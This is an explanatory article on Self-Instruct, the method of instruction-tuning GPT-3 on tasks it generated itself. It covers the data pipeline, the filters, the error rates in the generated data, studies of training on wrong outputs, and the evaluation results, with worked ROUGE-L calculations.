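# Instruction tuning on self-generated instructions (Self-Instruct) and its effect on in-context learning

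## Base models, instructions and examples in the prompt

Self-Instruct trains a language model to follow written instructions, using data the model generated itself. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced the method. They started from 175 human-written tasks, had OpenAI's GPT-3 write tens of thousands more, and then trained GPT-3 on the result. Self-Instruct is a form of instruction tuning, which is supervised training on instructions (sometimes with an input) paired with desired outputs.

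Before instruction tuning, people usually got a language model to do a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Large models can pick up a task from such examples, an ability called in-context learning. Instruction tuning makes the examples less necessary, but its effect on a model's ability to use them is less settled.

### What a base model does with an instruction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the tokens which really do come next in a huge body of text get high probability. For a text of tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ the quantity that pretraining reduces is

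$$L_{\text{pretrain}} = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $t_{<j}$ for all the tokens before the $j$-th. To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that has had pretraining and no further training is a base model. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, is the base model at the centre of the Self-Instruct experiments.

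This loss is computed the same way for instructions as for any other text. If the prompt is a request, the model continues it as a document that contains a request. The continuation may be an answer, but it may also be more essay topics, if the request reads like one item in a list, or a set of answer options, if it reads like an exam question.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give two examples of GPT-3 continuing a prompt instead of doing the task. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. When they gave it a short program and asked about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. They chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour but did not select the outputs. They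 also note that GPT-3 answers the question about the program roughly half the time, so the answer is often one of several likely continuations. Fortune (2022) described the same behaviour, saying that GPT-3 might well continue a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with similar requests. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing the task that the user wants.

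### One task, two prompts

One of the human-written tasks in *Self-Instruct* reads "Classify the sentiment of the sentence into positive, negative, or mixed." With an invented sentence to classify, it makes this prompt:

```
Classify the sentiment of the sentence into positive, negative, or mixed.

Sentence: The soup was excellent, but we waited an hour for it.
Sentiment:
```

This is a zero-shot prompt: it describes the task and contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt for the same task adds some:

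```
Classify the sentiment of the sentence into positive, negative, or mixed.

Sentence: My train was late and the heating had failed.
Sentiment: negative

Sentence: The new library is bright and quiet.
Sentiment: positive

Sentence: He sings well but forgot half the words.
Sentiment: mixed

Sentence: The soup was excellent, but we waited an hour for it.
Sentiment:
```

The right continuation is "mixed" in both cases. After the first prompt, a base model might produce that word or a paragraph about restaurants. The second prompt has a visible pattern in which "Sentiment:" is followed three times by one of three words and then a blank line. Another of those words is by far the most likely continuation, so continuing the text amounts to doing the task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly treats in-context learning as a form of pattern completion, and the textbook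 *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes few-shot prompting as supplying a pattern that maps inputs to outputs.

A demonstration is a solved example in the prompt. In-context learning means doing a task from demonstrations, without changing the model's weights. Brown and colleagues used the term more broadly, for prompts with an instruction, demonstrations or both, after which the model completes further cases "simply by predicting what comes next". In their few-shot tests, they typically gave GPT-3 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in its 2,048-token window.

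The word "learning" can mislead, because Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, repeats the caution but notes that practitioners often use the term to mean learning a new task. In the sentiment example, the demonstrations may do little more than show the format, since GPT-3's pretraining data presumably included many sentiment labels.

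How much demonstrations help depends on the task. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, its score rose from 81.5 to 85.0. The gap was much wider on some other tasks, and in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) point to reading comprehension, question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They conjecture that a prompt without demonstrations often looks unlike anything in the pretraining text, which would fit the frog story.

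Demonstrations can also get a base model to follow instructions in general. Ouyang and colleagues put one fixed few-shot prefix before each user's prompt to GPT-3. Two of them had each spent an hour experimenting with prefixes, and they used the best one. Human raters preferred the outputs of their trained model, InstructGPT, to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to those of GPT-3 with the prefix in 71%. The prefix thus made up part of the difference, but the raters still clearly preferred the trained model.

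### Training on instructions

Supervised fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on pairs of prompts and desired outputs. It was originally used to train a model for one task at a time, and each task needed thousands of labelled examples. Instruction tuning instead uses many tasks, each described in words, with the aim of producing a model that can follow instructions for tasks outside the training set.

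The loss is almost the same as in pretraining, except that the sum runs over the output tokens only. In the notation used above, the version that Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) give in *How Far Can Camels Go?* is

$$L_{\text{tune}} = -\sum_{j \,:\, t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $Y$ is the set of tokens in the desired output. Researchers call this masking the prompt. The model still reads the prompt tokens, because they are part of $t_{<j}$, but it gets no credit for predicting them. Training therefore does not push it towards writing instructions, only towards writing what should come after them.

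For the zero-shot sentiment prompt above, we can assume for simplicity that "mixed" is a single token followed by an end-of-text marker. If the model gives "mixed" a probability of 0.2 and then gives the end marker 0.5, the loss is $-\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5$, or about 2.30. If training raises these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16. Including the end marker in the loss teaches the model to stop. Wang, Kordi and colleagues used the same masking when they tuned GPT-3. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let them set the prompt's weight in the loss, and they chose zero because it worked better.

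### Instruction tuning in 2022

By 2022 several groups had shown that the approach works, each with data that people had written or adapted. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the term "instruction tuning", took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on the mixture, leaving out every dataset of the type they meant to test. The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, collected prompts from 36 contributors and trained T0, a model about one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets of kinds absent from its training. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, assembled 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors, each with a full written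 definition, and set aside 119 English tasks for testing. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on outputs that about 40 contractors wrote for some 13,000 prompts, many of them from customers, and then applied reinforcement learning based on the contractors' rankings of model outputs.

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph. When the task is already to continue a text, instructions and instruction tuning add little.

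All of this depended on people writing tasks, which limited how far models could improve. Wang, Mishra and colleagues found that performance on unseen tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of tasks. Performance levelled off at 64 examples per task, so further improvement required new tasks, which take the most human effort to produce. Each contribution to *Super-NaturalInstructions* went through about four to six rounds of review over several days. Wei and colleagues had adapted existing datasets because writing many tasks from scratch "would be resource-intensive".

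Existing datasets also don't match what users ask for. According to Ouyang and colleagues, classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When they tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN or T0 data, it did about as well on customers' prompts as untuned GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. Their own data was better suited, but OpenAI kept it private. Having a base model write the tasks itself is therefore appealing, if the tasks turn out to be good enough.

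### Scoring the answers

Comparing models across a hundred different tasks requires a score that applies to all of them. *Super-NaturalInstructions* and *Self-Instruct* both use ROUGE-L, which Lin (2004) devised in *ROUGE* for judging automatic summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference answer $X$ of $m$ words and a model's answer $Y$ of $n$ words, recall $R$, precision $P$ and the combined score $F$ are

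$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With $\beta = 1$ they count equally, and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The answer "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" shares two in order and scores 0.5. The measure depends on word order but not on meaning, so "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.5.

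When the reference answer is short, extra words sharply lower precision. Suppose the reference is "mixed" and the model writes 40 words, one of which is "mixed". Recall is 1 and precision is 1/40, so $F$ at $\beta = 1$ is about 0.05, even though the model gave the right label. Many earlier evaluations could not detect this kind of failure. Brown and colleagues and the T0 team scored multiple-choice tasks by checking which of the listed options the model assigned the highest probability, so the model had no chance to add extra words.

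Wang, Mishra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between ROUGE-L and accuracy on classification tasks. ROUGE-L is a poor measure of performance on some other tasks, such as correcting grammar, where copying the input scores well. For reference, they report that copying the output of a random demonstration scores 28.5 on the 119 English test tasks, and a model trained directly on those tasks scores 74.3.

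### Does obeying instructions affect the use of demonstrations?

GPT-3 scored 6.8 on these 119 tasks when Wang, Kordi and colleagues gave it only the definition of each task. It mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. It scored 45.0 when Wang, Mishra and colleagues gave it the definition and two demonstrations. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the demonstrations, because the second team cut outputs off at 128 tokens while the first allowed 1,024, and a shorter limit by itself raises precision. Even so, GPT-3 clearly had considerable ability that the definition alone did not bring out.

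Self-Instruct trains GPT-3 to respond to a task definition with no demonstrations in the prompt. Each training example consists of an instruction, sometimes an input, and an output. The paper tests the tuned model mainly zero-shot, so its scores provide little evidence about whether the model still makes good use of demonstrations.

Results from older instruction-tuned models do not settle this either. FLAN improved on every type of task when Wei and colleagues added demonstrations to the prompt, but they had trained that version on prompts with demonstrations. One experiment in *Super-NaturalInstructions* comes closer to settling it. A three-billion-parameter model trained only on definitions scored 45.0 with a definition in the prompt, and only 46.4 with two demonstrations added. The same model trained on definitions with two demonstrations scored 54.3.

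Training without demonstrations may not have damaged the model's ability to use them, because the model was a version of T5, a Google model family that may never have had much of that ability. Without instruction tuning, even the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored just 30.2 with two demonstrations, hardly better than copying one of their outputs. GPT-3 did have the ability, and training a model like it to follow instructions without demonstrations might improve its use of demonstrations, weaken it, or leave it much the same.

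## How Self-Instruct builds its training data

Self-Instruct uses in-context learning to produce training data that contains no demonstrations. GPT-3 responds poorly to an instruction alone but continues a pattern well, so Wang and colleagues showed it examples at every stage. They gave it a list of instructions to get more instructions, and solved tasks to get inputs and outputs.

In their notation, a task $t$ has one instruction $I_t$ and at least one instance, which is a pair of an input $X_{t,i}$ and an output $Y_{t,i}$. The trained model $M$ should give

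$$M(I_t, X_{t,i}) = Y_{t,i}$$

The input may be empty, because whether a task needs one depends partly on how the instruction is worded. "Write an essay about school safety" needs no input, but the same task can be written as "Write an essay about the given topic", with "school safety" as the input. Wang and colleagues allowed both forms to make the data more varied.

### The seed tasks

The research team and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one instance. Twenty-five are classification tasks, where the output is one of a small set of labels. The other 150 range from converting a temperature to writing an email that turns down a job offer.

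GPT-3 is more likely to generate programming tasks if the seed tasks in its prompt include some. The choice of seeds also affects how fair the later tests are. The team wrote the seeds without consulting existing datasets, and measured how similar each seed instruction is to its closest match in each of the two test sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ROUGE-L was 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions and 0.34 for the 252 instructions that the team wrote to resemble users' requests. One seed instruction, "answer the following question", appears word for word in the second set, but with a very different question.

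### Writing new instructions

For each call to GPT-3, a program draws eight instructions from the pool of tasks, six written by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and puts them in a numbered list. With instructions from the actual data, a prompt could look like this:

```
Come up with a series of tasks:

Task 1: Sort the given list ascendingly.
Task 2: Find the four smallest perfect numbers.
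Task 3: Write a letter from the perspective of a cat.
Task 4: Select the oldest person from the list.
Task 5: Converting 85 F to Celsius.
Task 6: What are some ways we can make our school more eco-friendly?
Task 7: Rank these countries by their population.
Task 8: Find out the toxic word or phrase in the sentence.
Task 9:
```

GPT-3 wrote tasks 3 and 6. It tends to answer a request with more requests, which is useful for extending the list. It continues from "Task 9:", and the program stops it when it reaches number 16, so one call yields up to seven new instructions.

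Wang and colleagues included the two generated instructions to make the results more diverse. The six human-written ones presumably keep GPT-3's usual mistakes from building up in the list.

### Writing inputs and outputs

*Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a dissertation that includes the Self-Instruct work, illustrates the remaining steps with an instruction GPT-3 wrote: "Give me a quote from a famous person on this topic."

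GPT-3 first decides whether the instruction describes a classification task, because those tasks need a different prompt from the rest. The prompt for this step contains 12 classification instructions and 19 others from the seed tasks, each followed by "Yes" or "No". Some are borderline. For example, picking the oldest person from a list counts as classification, but ranking countries by population does not. GPT-3 answered "No" for the request for a quote.

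GPT-3 then received a prompt that showed several seed tasks with complete instances and ended with the new instruction. It wrote the input first and then the output. In one example, the input was the topic "The importance of being honest", and the output was a line attributed to Thomas Jefferson that calls honesty "the first chapter in the book of wisdom". If a task needed no input, GPT-3 could write the output directly.

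This order worked badly for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so most instances had the same label. A model trained on such data could do well by giving that label every time. Writing the input first amounts to sampling from

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

so the labels are as unbalanced as the inputs that the model tends to write. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order. GPT-3 first writes a possible label $y$ and then an input $x$ to fit it, and repeats this for each label. In the prompt for this step, one of the demonstrations is the seed task about positive, negative and mixed sentences, with a sentence under each of the three labels.

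GPT-3 also used this approach for another of its instructions, to find out whether a text is for or against abortion. It wrote the label "Pro-abortion" and then a text arguing that women should have the right to choose. The approach depends on the text fitting the label, and no later step checks that it does. It also did not fully solve the original problem, as Wang and colleagues still list balanced labels among the method's difficulties.

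The instance prompts always use the same seed tasks as demonstrations. As a result, GPT-3 wrote few instances per instruction, about 1.6 on average, and a wrong output never becomes a demonstration for later outputs. Only the instructions go back into the prompts, so mistakes in the outputs do not build up from round to round.

The human-written demonstrations are not perfect either. In one of them, the task is to list all the country names in a paragraph about a James Bond novel, but the answer wrongly includes "English", "British", "German" and "Chinese".

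### Sampling settings

Wang and colleagues used different settings for the three kinds of call:

| Step | Temperature | Top-p | Presence penalty | Maximum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Checking for classification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Writing instances | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 300 |

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$, and at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

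$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 changes these to about 0.46, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.06, which favors the likely tokens more. A top-p of 0.5 then limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.5, here the first two, and the program picks between them with probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. As the temperature approaches 0, the most probable token gets all the probability, and the same prompt gives the same output each time.

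The presence penalty lowers the score of every token that the model has already produced in the current continuation, which discourages repetition.

Wang and colleagues report only that these settings worked well, but the reasoning seems fairly clear. A list of instructions should be varied, and there is no single right way to continue it. For an output, the model's most likely answer is usually its best one. The penalty of 1.5 probably prevents loops, but it also works against correct outputs that have to repeat words from the input, such as a sorted list or a corrected sentence.

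### The filters

Self-Instruct adds a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score with every instruction already there is below 0.7. Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the ocean" and GPT-3 generates "Write a poem about the sea". Both have six words, and their longest common subsequence is the first five, so precision and recall are both 5/6. The ROUGE-L score combines the two and is also 5/6, or about 0.83, so the program rejects the second instruction.

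Because ROUGE-L ignores meaning, the filter can accept near-duplicates and reject distinct tasks. "Compose some verses on the sea" is nearly the same task as the first instruction, but the two share only the word "the", so it scores 0.17 and would pass. "Convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit" and "Convert a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius" are different tasks, but five of their seven words match in order, so they score 0.71 and the program would reject whichever came second.

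The program also drops instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because GPT-3 handles only text. It removes duplicate instances, instances whose output repeats the input, and instructions that are too long or too short. If two instances have the same input but different outputs, it removes both, which catches some contradictions. No other step checks whether an output is correct.

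### Training and cost

For training, a program joins each instruction and its input into a prompt. It sometimes adds "Task:" before the instruction, "Input:" before the input, or "Output:" at the end, and it varies the number of line breaks. These variations are meant to keep the model from depending on one layout.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data for just two epochs (full passes through the data) to avoid overfitting. They computed the loss only on the outputs and otherwise used the default settings of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI did not disclose which weights the service updates or which optimiser it uses.

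Generating the data cost about $600 and training on it cost $338, a total of less than two cents per instruction. OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, so $600 paid for about 30 million tokens, but the finished data contains only about three million words. Most of the $600 must have gone to demonstrations, which GPT-3 had to process again with every call, and to text that the filters removed.

### What GPT-3 wrote

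The final dataset contains 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. Classification tasks make up 11,584 of the instructions (22%), compared with 14% of the seed tasks. The input is empty in 35,878 instances (44%).

The texts are short, averaging 15.9 words for instructions, 12.7 for non-empty inputs, and 18.9 for outputs. When GPT-3 is trained on this data, the loss covers only the outputs, which total roughly 1.6 million words.

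To measure diversity, Wang and colleagues used a parser to extract the main verb and its direct object, such as "write" and "essay", from the instructions. They found such a pair in 26,559 instructions, and the rest were mostly questions or more complex sentences. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, account for 14% of all the instructions, which suggests a wide spread, but they account for more than a quarter of the instructions with a verb-object pair.

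Self-Instruct also compared each generated instruction with its most similar seed and found many with little overlap. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter had already removed every instruction with an overlap score of 0.7 or more. The examples are more persuasive. They include a letter from a cat to its owner, a description of a video game using only verbs, and advice on finding an affordable flat.

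### How much of it is right

To check the quality, one of the researchers looked at 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input suitable? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

With a sample of 200, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 61%. If the sample is representative, the full data contains around 35,000 wrong outputs.

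GPT-3 gave correct outputs more often when the instruction was valid and the input suitable. Based on how many examples met each condition, between 71% and 79% of the sample must have met both. Since 54% of the sample had a valid instruction, a suitable input and a correct output, GPT-3 was correct in roughly 68% to 76% of the examples that met both conditions.

However, the standard for validity was not very strict. The examples marked as fully valid include an explanation of how to tie shoelaces that involves wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

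The generated data contains several kinds of errors. When asked how to buy a car anonymously with bitcoins, GPT-3 wrote a fluent explanation that wrongly has the seller sign the buyer's transaction. It responded to "What is your salary?" with Python code. For a task about finding the person with the highest salary, the input was meaningless lists of numbers and the output was "Highest salary".

In another case, the instruction was to identify an author's attitude to part-time work. GPT-3 left the input empty and put both the author's paragraph and the answer in the output. The researcher marked the output as valid and the input as invalid. But since the loss covers the whole output, this example trains the model to invent a text and then answer a question about it.

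### Learning from wrong outputs

Self-Instruct greatly improved GPT-3 despite the flawed examples in its training data. Wang and colleagues argue that most of these examples still give the model useful guidance because they are in the correct format or partially correct.

Learning the format can make a large difference. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions with one instance per task. On unseen classification tasks, the share of its outputs that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%, but choosing a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6%, so the model had learned little more than to output one of the labels. With 200 instances per task, the model also learned something about the answers, and accuracy reached 52%.

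Kung and Peng trained on correct outputs, so their result shows how much the format helps but not whether models can learn it from wrong outputs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests this more directly by training three models on data in which up to 40% of the outputs were wrong. The wrong outputs were opposite labels in the sentiment task and answers taken at random from other questions in the question-answering task. As in Self-Instruct, the loss covered only the outputs.

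| Task and model | Before training | All outputs correct | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 0.5B | 70.0 | 94.4 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 7B | 1.1 | 94.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering, GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 31.6 |
| Question answering, Qwen2 0.5B | 41.0 | 68.0 | 49.7 |
| Question answering, Llama-2 7B | 20.0 | 85.7 | 73.9 |

The sentiment task has two possible labels, so a score near zero means that GPT-2 and Llama-2 rarely produced a label. For them, training with 40% wrong labels was far better than no training. Qwen2 scored 70% before training, and the same training made it worse. Wrong outputs therefore seem to help mainly when a model has not yet learned what an answer should look like. Before Self-Instruct, GPT-3 had not yet learned what a response to an instruction should look like.

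The loss function helps explain why a model trained on some wrong outputs still tends to give correct ones. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the outputs for similar inputs is wrong, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct output a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. At temperature 0, the model will still choose the correct output unless a single wrong output is more probable. With two labels, this requires $\varepsilon$ to be below one half. If the wrong outputs are all different, each gets very little probability, so the correct output can remain the most probable at a much higher $\varepsilon$. The translation results in the same study fit this. Llama-2 scored 50.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, after training with 40% of the reference translations replaced by unrelated sentences, compared with 52.0 after training on clean data and 16.6 before training.

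Errors in the prompt matter much less than errors in the output, as expected when the loss does not cover the prompt. Adding typos to the inputs had almost no effect on Llama-2's sentiment score. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) even suggests that training on altered instructions can make models more robust. The wrong outputs in the Self-Instruct data are therefore a bigger concern than the 8% of invalid instructions.

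It is less clear that the right format is enough when the outputs contain no correct information. *OraclePhys* (2026) tested this on a structural engineering task, ranking the storeys of a building. Training on answers in the right format but in shuffled order barely changed the model's performance. However, *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) found that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model got better at logic puzzles even when every answer in its training data was wrong. The puzzles require working out which people are lying, so a wrong answer can still be right about most of them.

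Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found something similar with long solutions to mathematics problems. They trained an instruction-tuned model on solutions written by another model. Its average score rose from 56.7 to 66.3 with correct solutions, and to 63.1 with solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. When they shuffled all the reasoning steps in correct solutions, the score was 56.1, about the same as before training. When they replaced every digit with a random one, it fell to 2.7. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain many sound steps, and the model seems to have learned from those. Partial correctness therefore looks at least as important as format, the other reason Wang and colleagues give.

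Wrong answers in training data can do more harm to models that already follow instructions. In *RobustFT* (2024), a model trained on data with 30% wrong responses scored 8.9% lower than it did without that training. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o, which had already had instruction tuning and preference training, on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law. Nearly all the resulting models did worse than the original, and performance dropped steeply once more than half of the answers were wrong. The paper describes the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as dramatic in one place and insignificant in another.

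In most of these experiments, the researchers introduced the errors themselves. The errors in Self-Instruct came from GPT-3 at temperature 0, so they are close to what the model would have answered anyway if given demonstrations, and training on them is unlikely to make it lose much knowledge. But the errors are also likely to be consistent, because the model will tend to make the same mistake in similar cases. When it does, correct examples will not outnumber the incorrect ones in those cases.

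Correcting the outputs helped, as it should if that is right. Wang and colleagues used a later version of InstructGPT, trained partly with reinforcement learning, to rewrite all the outputs, and then trained GPT-3 on the new version. They report that the share of responses to the 252 user-style instructions that got the top rating rose from 44.4% to 54.4%. Training on the 175 seed tasks alone gave 31.0%.

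## What Self-Instruct changed in GPT-3

Before training on its own data, GPT-3 rarely carried out an instruction unless the prompt also contained demonstrations. Afterwards, it followed instructions without demonstrations about as well as InstructGPT-001, an early instruction-tuned GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human help. Wang, Kordi and colleagues tested this on the 119 held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, which come mostly from research datasets, and on 252 new instructions they wrote to resemble what a user might type.

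### Scores on the research tasks

The 119 tasks fall into 12 categories, including judging whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, rewriting questions and correcting grammar. Each model was tested on 100 inputs per task, and each prompt contained the task's written definition and one input. The GPT-3 models ran at temperature 0 and could generate up to 1,024 tokens.

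| Model | Parameters | Instruction-tuning data | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175B | None | 6.8 |
| T5-LM | 11B | None | 25.7 |
| T0 | 11B | T0 data | 33.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 175B | OpenAI's private data | 40.8 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11B | Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks | 46.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks | 49.5 |
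| GPT-3 | 175B | Self-Instruct data and those training tasks | 51.6 |

T5-LM is a version of T5 trained further to continue text, because the original T5 learned to fill in missing text. Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct on the benchmark's training tasks.

Self-Instruct raised GPT-3's score by 33.1 points and left it 0.9 points behind InstructGPT-001. OpenAI trained that version of InstructGPT without reinforcement learning, on human-written answers and on model outputs that its labelers had given the top score. Wang, Kordi and colleagues chose it for comparison because its training was the closest to their own. They also suspected that OpenAI had trained later versions on the test tasks, since the training data for those versions included recent user data.

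Training on data that resembled the test raised scores more than using a larger model. Among the 11-billion-parameter models, Tk-Instruct, which was trained on the benchmark's own training tasks, scored 12.9 points higher than T0. GPT-3 gained 11.6 points when it was trained on those tasks instead of T0's data. With the same kind of data, GPT-3 beat the smaller models by only 3.5 to 4.8 points, despite having 16 times as many parameters. Wang, Kordi and colleagues attribute the advantage of the benchmark's training tasks to their similarity to the test tasks in style and format.

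The Self-Instruct data has no such built-in resemblance to the test, yet the model trained on it scored 2.0 points higher than the one trained on the T0 data, which took extensive human work to create. To save on training costs, the team sampled about 50,000 instances from each human-made collection, comparable in size to the Self-Instruct data. Adding the Self-Instruct data to the benchmark's training tasks raised the score by a further 2.1 points, so the two kinds of data are not entirely interchangeable.

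### Ratings on user-style instructions

Research tasks are heavily skewed towards classification, which few people use a language model for. For the second test, some of the researchers listed areas where a model might be useful, such as email, social media, office software, entertainment and programming. They then wrote instructions for each area, with one reference answer per instruction.

ROUGE-L is of little use for judging an email or a program, and ordinary crdworkers could not check many of the answers. Two of the researchers who had written the instructions therefore rated the responses themselves, on four levels:

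| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Valid and satisfying |
| B | Acceptable, with minor errors or imperfections |
| C | Relevant, but with significant errors |
| D | Irrelevant or invalid |

The tuned GPT-3 got an A for listing the pros and cons of remote working. It got a B for giving the code of a pinkish colour that did not quite match the description, and a C for translating a logical formula into English incorrectly. It got a D when, told to write a work ticket for a new employee's first days, it wrote an email asking the manager to explain how that process works.

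After training on the full Self-Instruct data, GPT-3 got an A on 44.4% of its responses. Its share of acceptable responses, those graded A or B, was 5 percentage points below InstructGPT-001's. It did far better than the versions of GPT-3 trained on T0 data or Super-NaturalInstructions, although the Super-NaturalInstructions version had beaten it by 9.6 points on the benchmark. Training on research tasks apparently does not transfer very well to requests for emails and travel plans.

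A five-point difference on 252 instructions is about 13 responses. If we treat the two models' results as independent samples, chance could produce a difference of up to about 9 points in either direction. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same instructions, but we still can't be sure which model is better.

The raters agreed on their standards beforehand and then worked separately. They saw the responses in random order without the names of the models. To measure how far they agreed, Wang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

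$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.58 on the four levels and 0.75 on the simpler question of whether a response was acceptable. If chance agreement on the four levels were 30%, for example, a kappa of 0.58 would mean that the raters gave the same rating to about 71% of the responses. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.81, so many of the disagreements must have been between neighbouring levels.

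The published results come from only one of the two raters, though the other's ratings show the same trends. The raters had also designed the method and may share a preference for the kind of answer it produces. Hiding the models' names protects against open favouritism but not against this shared preference.

### Where the 33 points come from

GPT-3's starting score of 6.8 is less than half the 14.2 that Wang, Mishra and colleagues report for copying the input. The score is low partly because GPT-3 did not stop generating text, which sharply reduces ROUGE-L.

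When GPT-3 was writing the training data, it stopped as soon as it produced a stop sequence such as "Task:". Wang, Kordi and colleagues used no stop sequence in the tests, so GPT-3 could keep writing until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

The effect on the score is easy to work out. When recall and precision count equally, the ROUGE-L score of a reference of $m$ words and an output of $n$ words, with a longest common subsequence of $L$ words, simplifies to

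$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the model gives the reference answer word for word and then adds $k$ stray words. Now $L = m$ and $n = m + k$, so

$$F = \frac{2m}{2m+k}$$

A correct one-word answer followed by 99 stray words scores $2/101$, or about 0.02. Longer answers suffer less:

| Length of correct answer | No stray words | 10 stray words | 99 stray words | 700 stray words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
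| 1 word | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 5 words | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 20 words | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Most answers in Super-NaturalInstructions are short. A model could get every one right and still score below GPT-3's 6.8 if it kept writing to the length limit. That score is therefore poor evidence of how often GPT-3 produced the right answer, and some of the 33-point gain must come from learning to answer and then stop.

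Base models commonly keep writing after they have answered a question. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a base model that often gave the correct answer on a set of reasoning tasks but then added irrelevant text, which lowered its score under strict scoring. The likely cause was that its training had never rewarded it for ending the text at the right place. In Self-Instruct, every training output ends where an answer should end.

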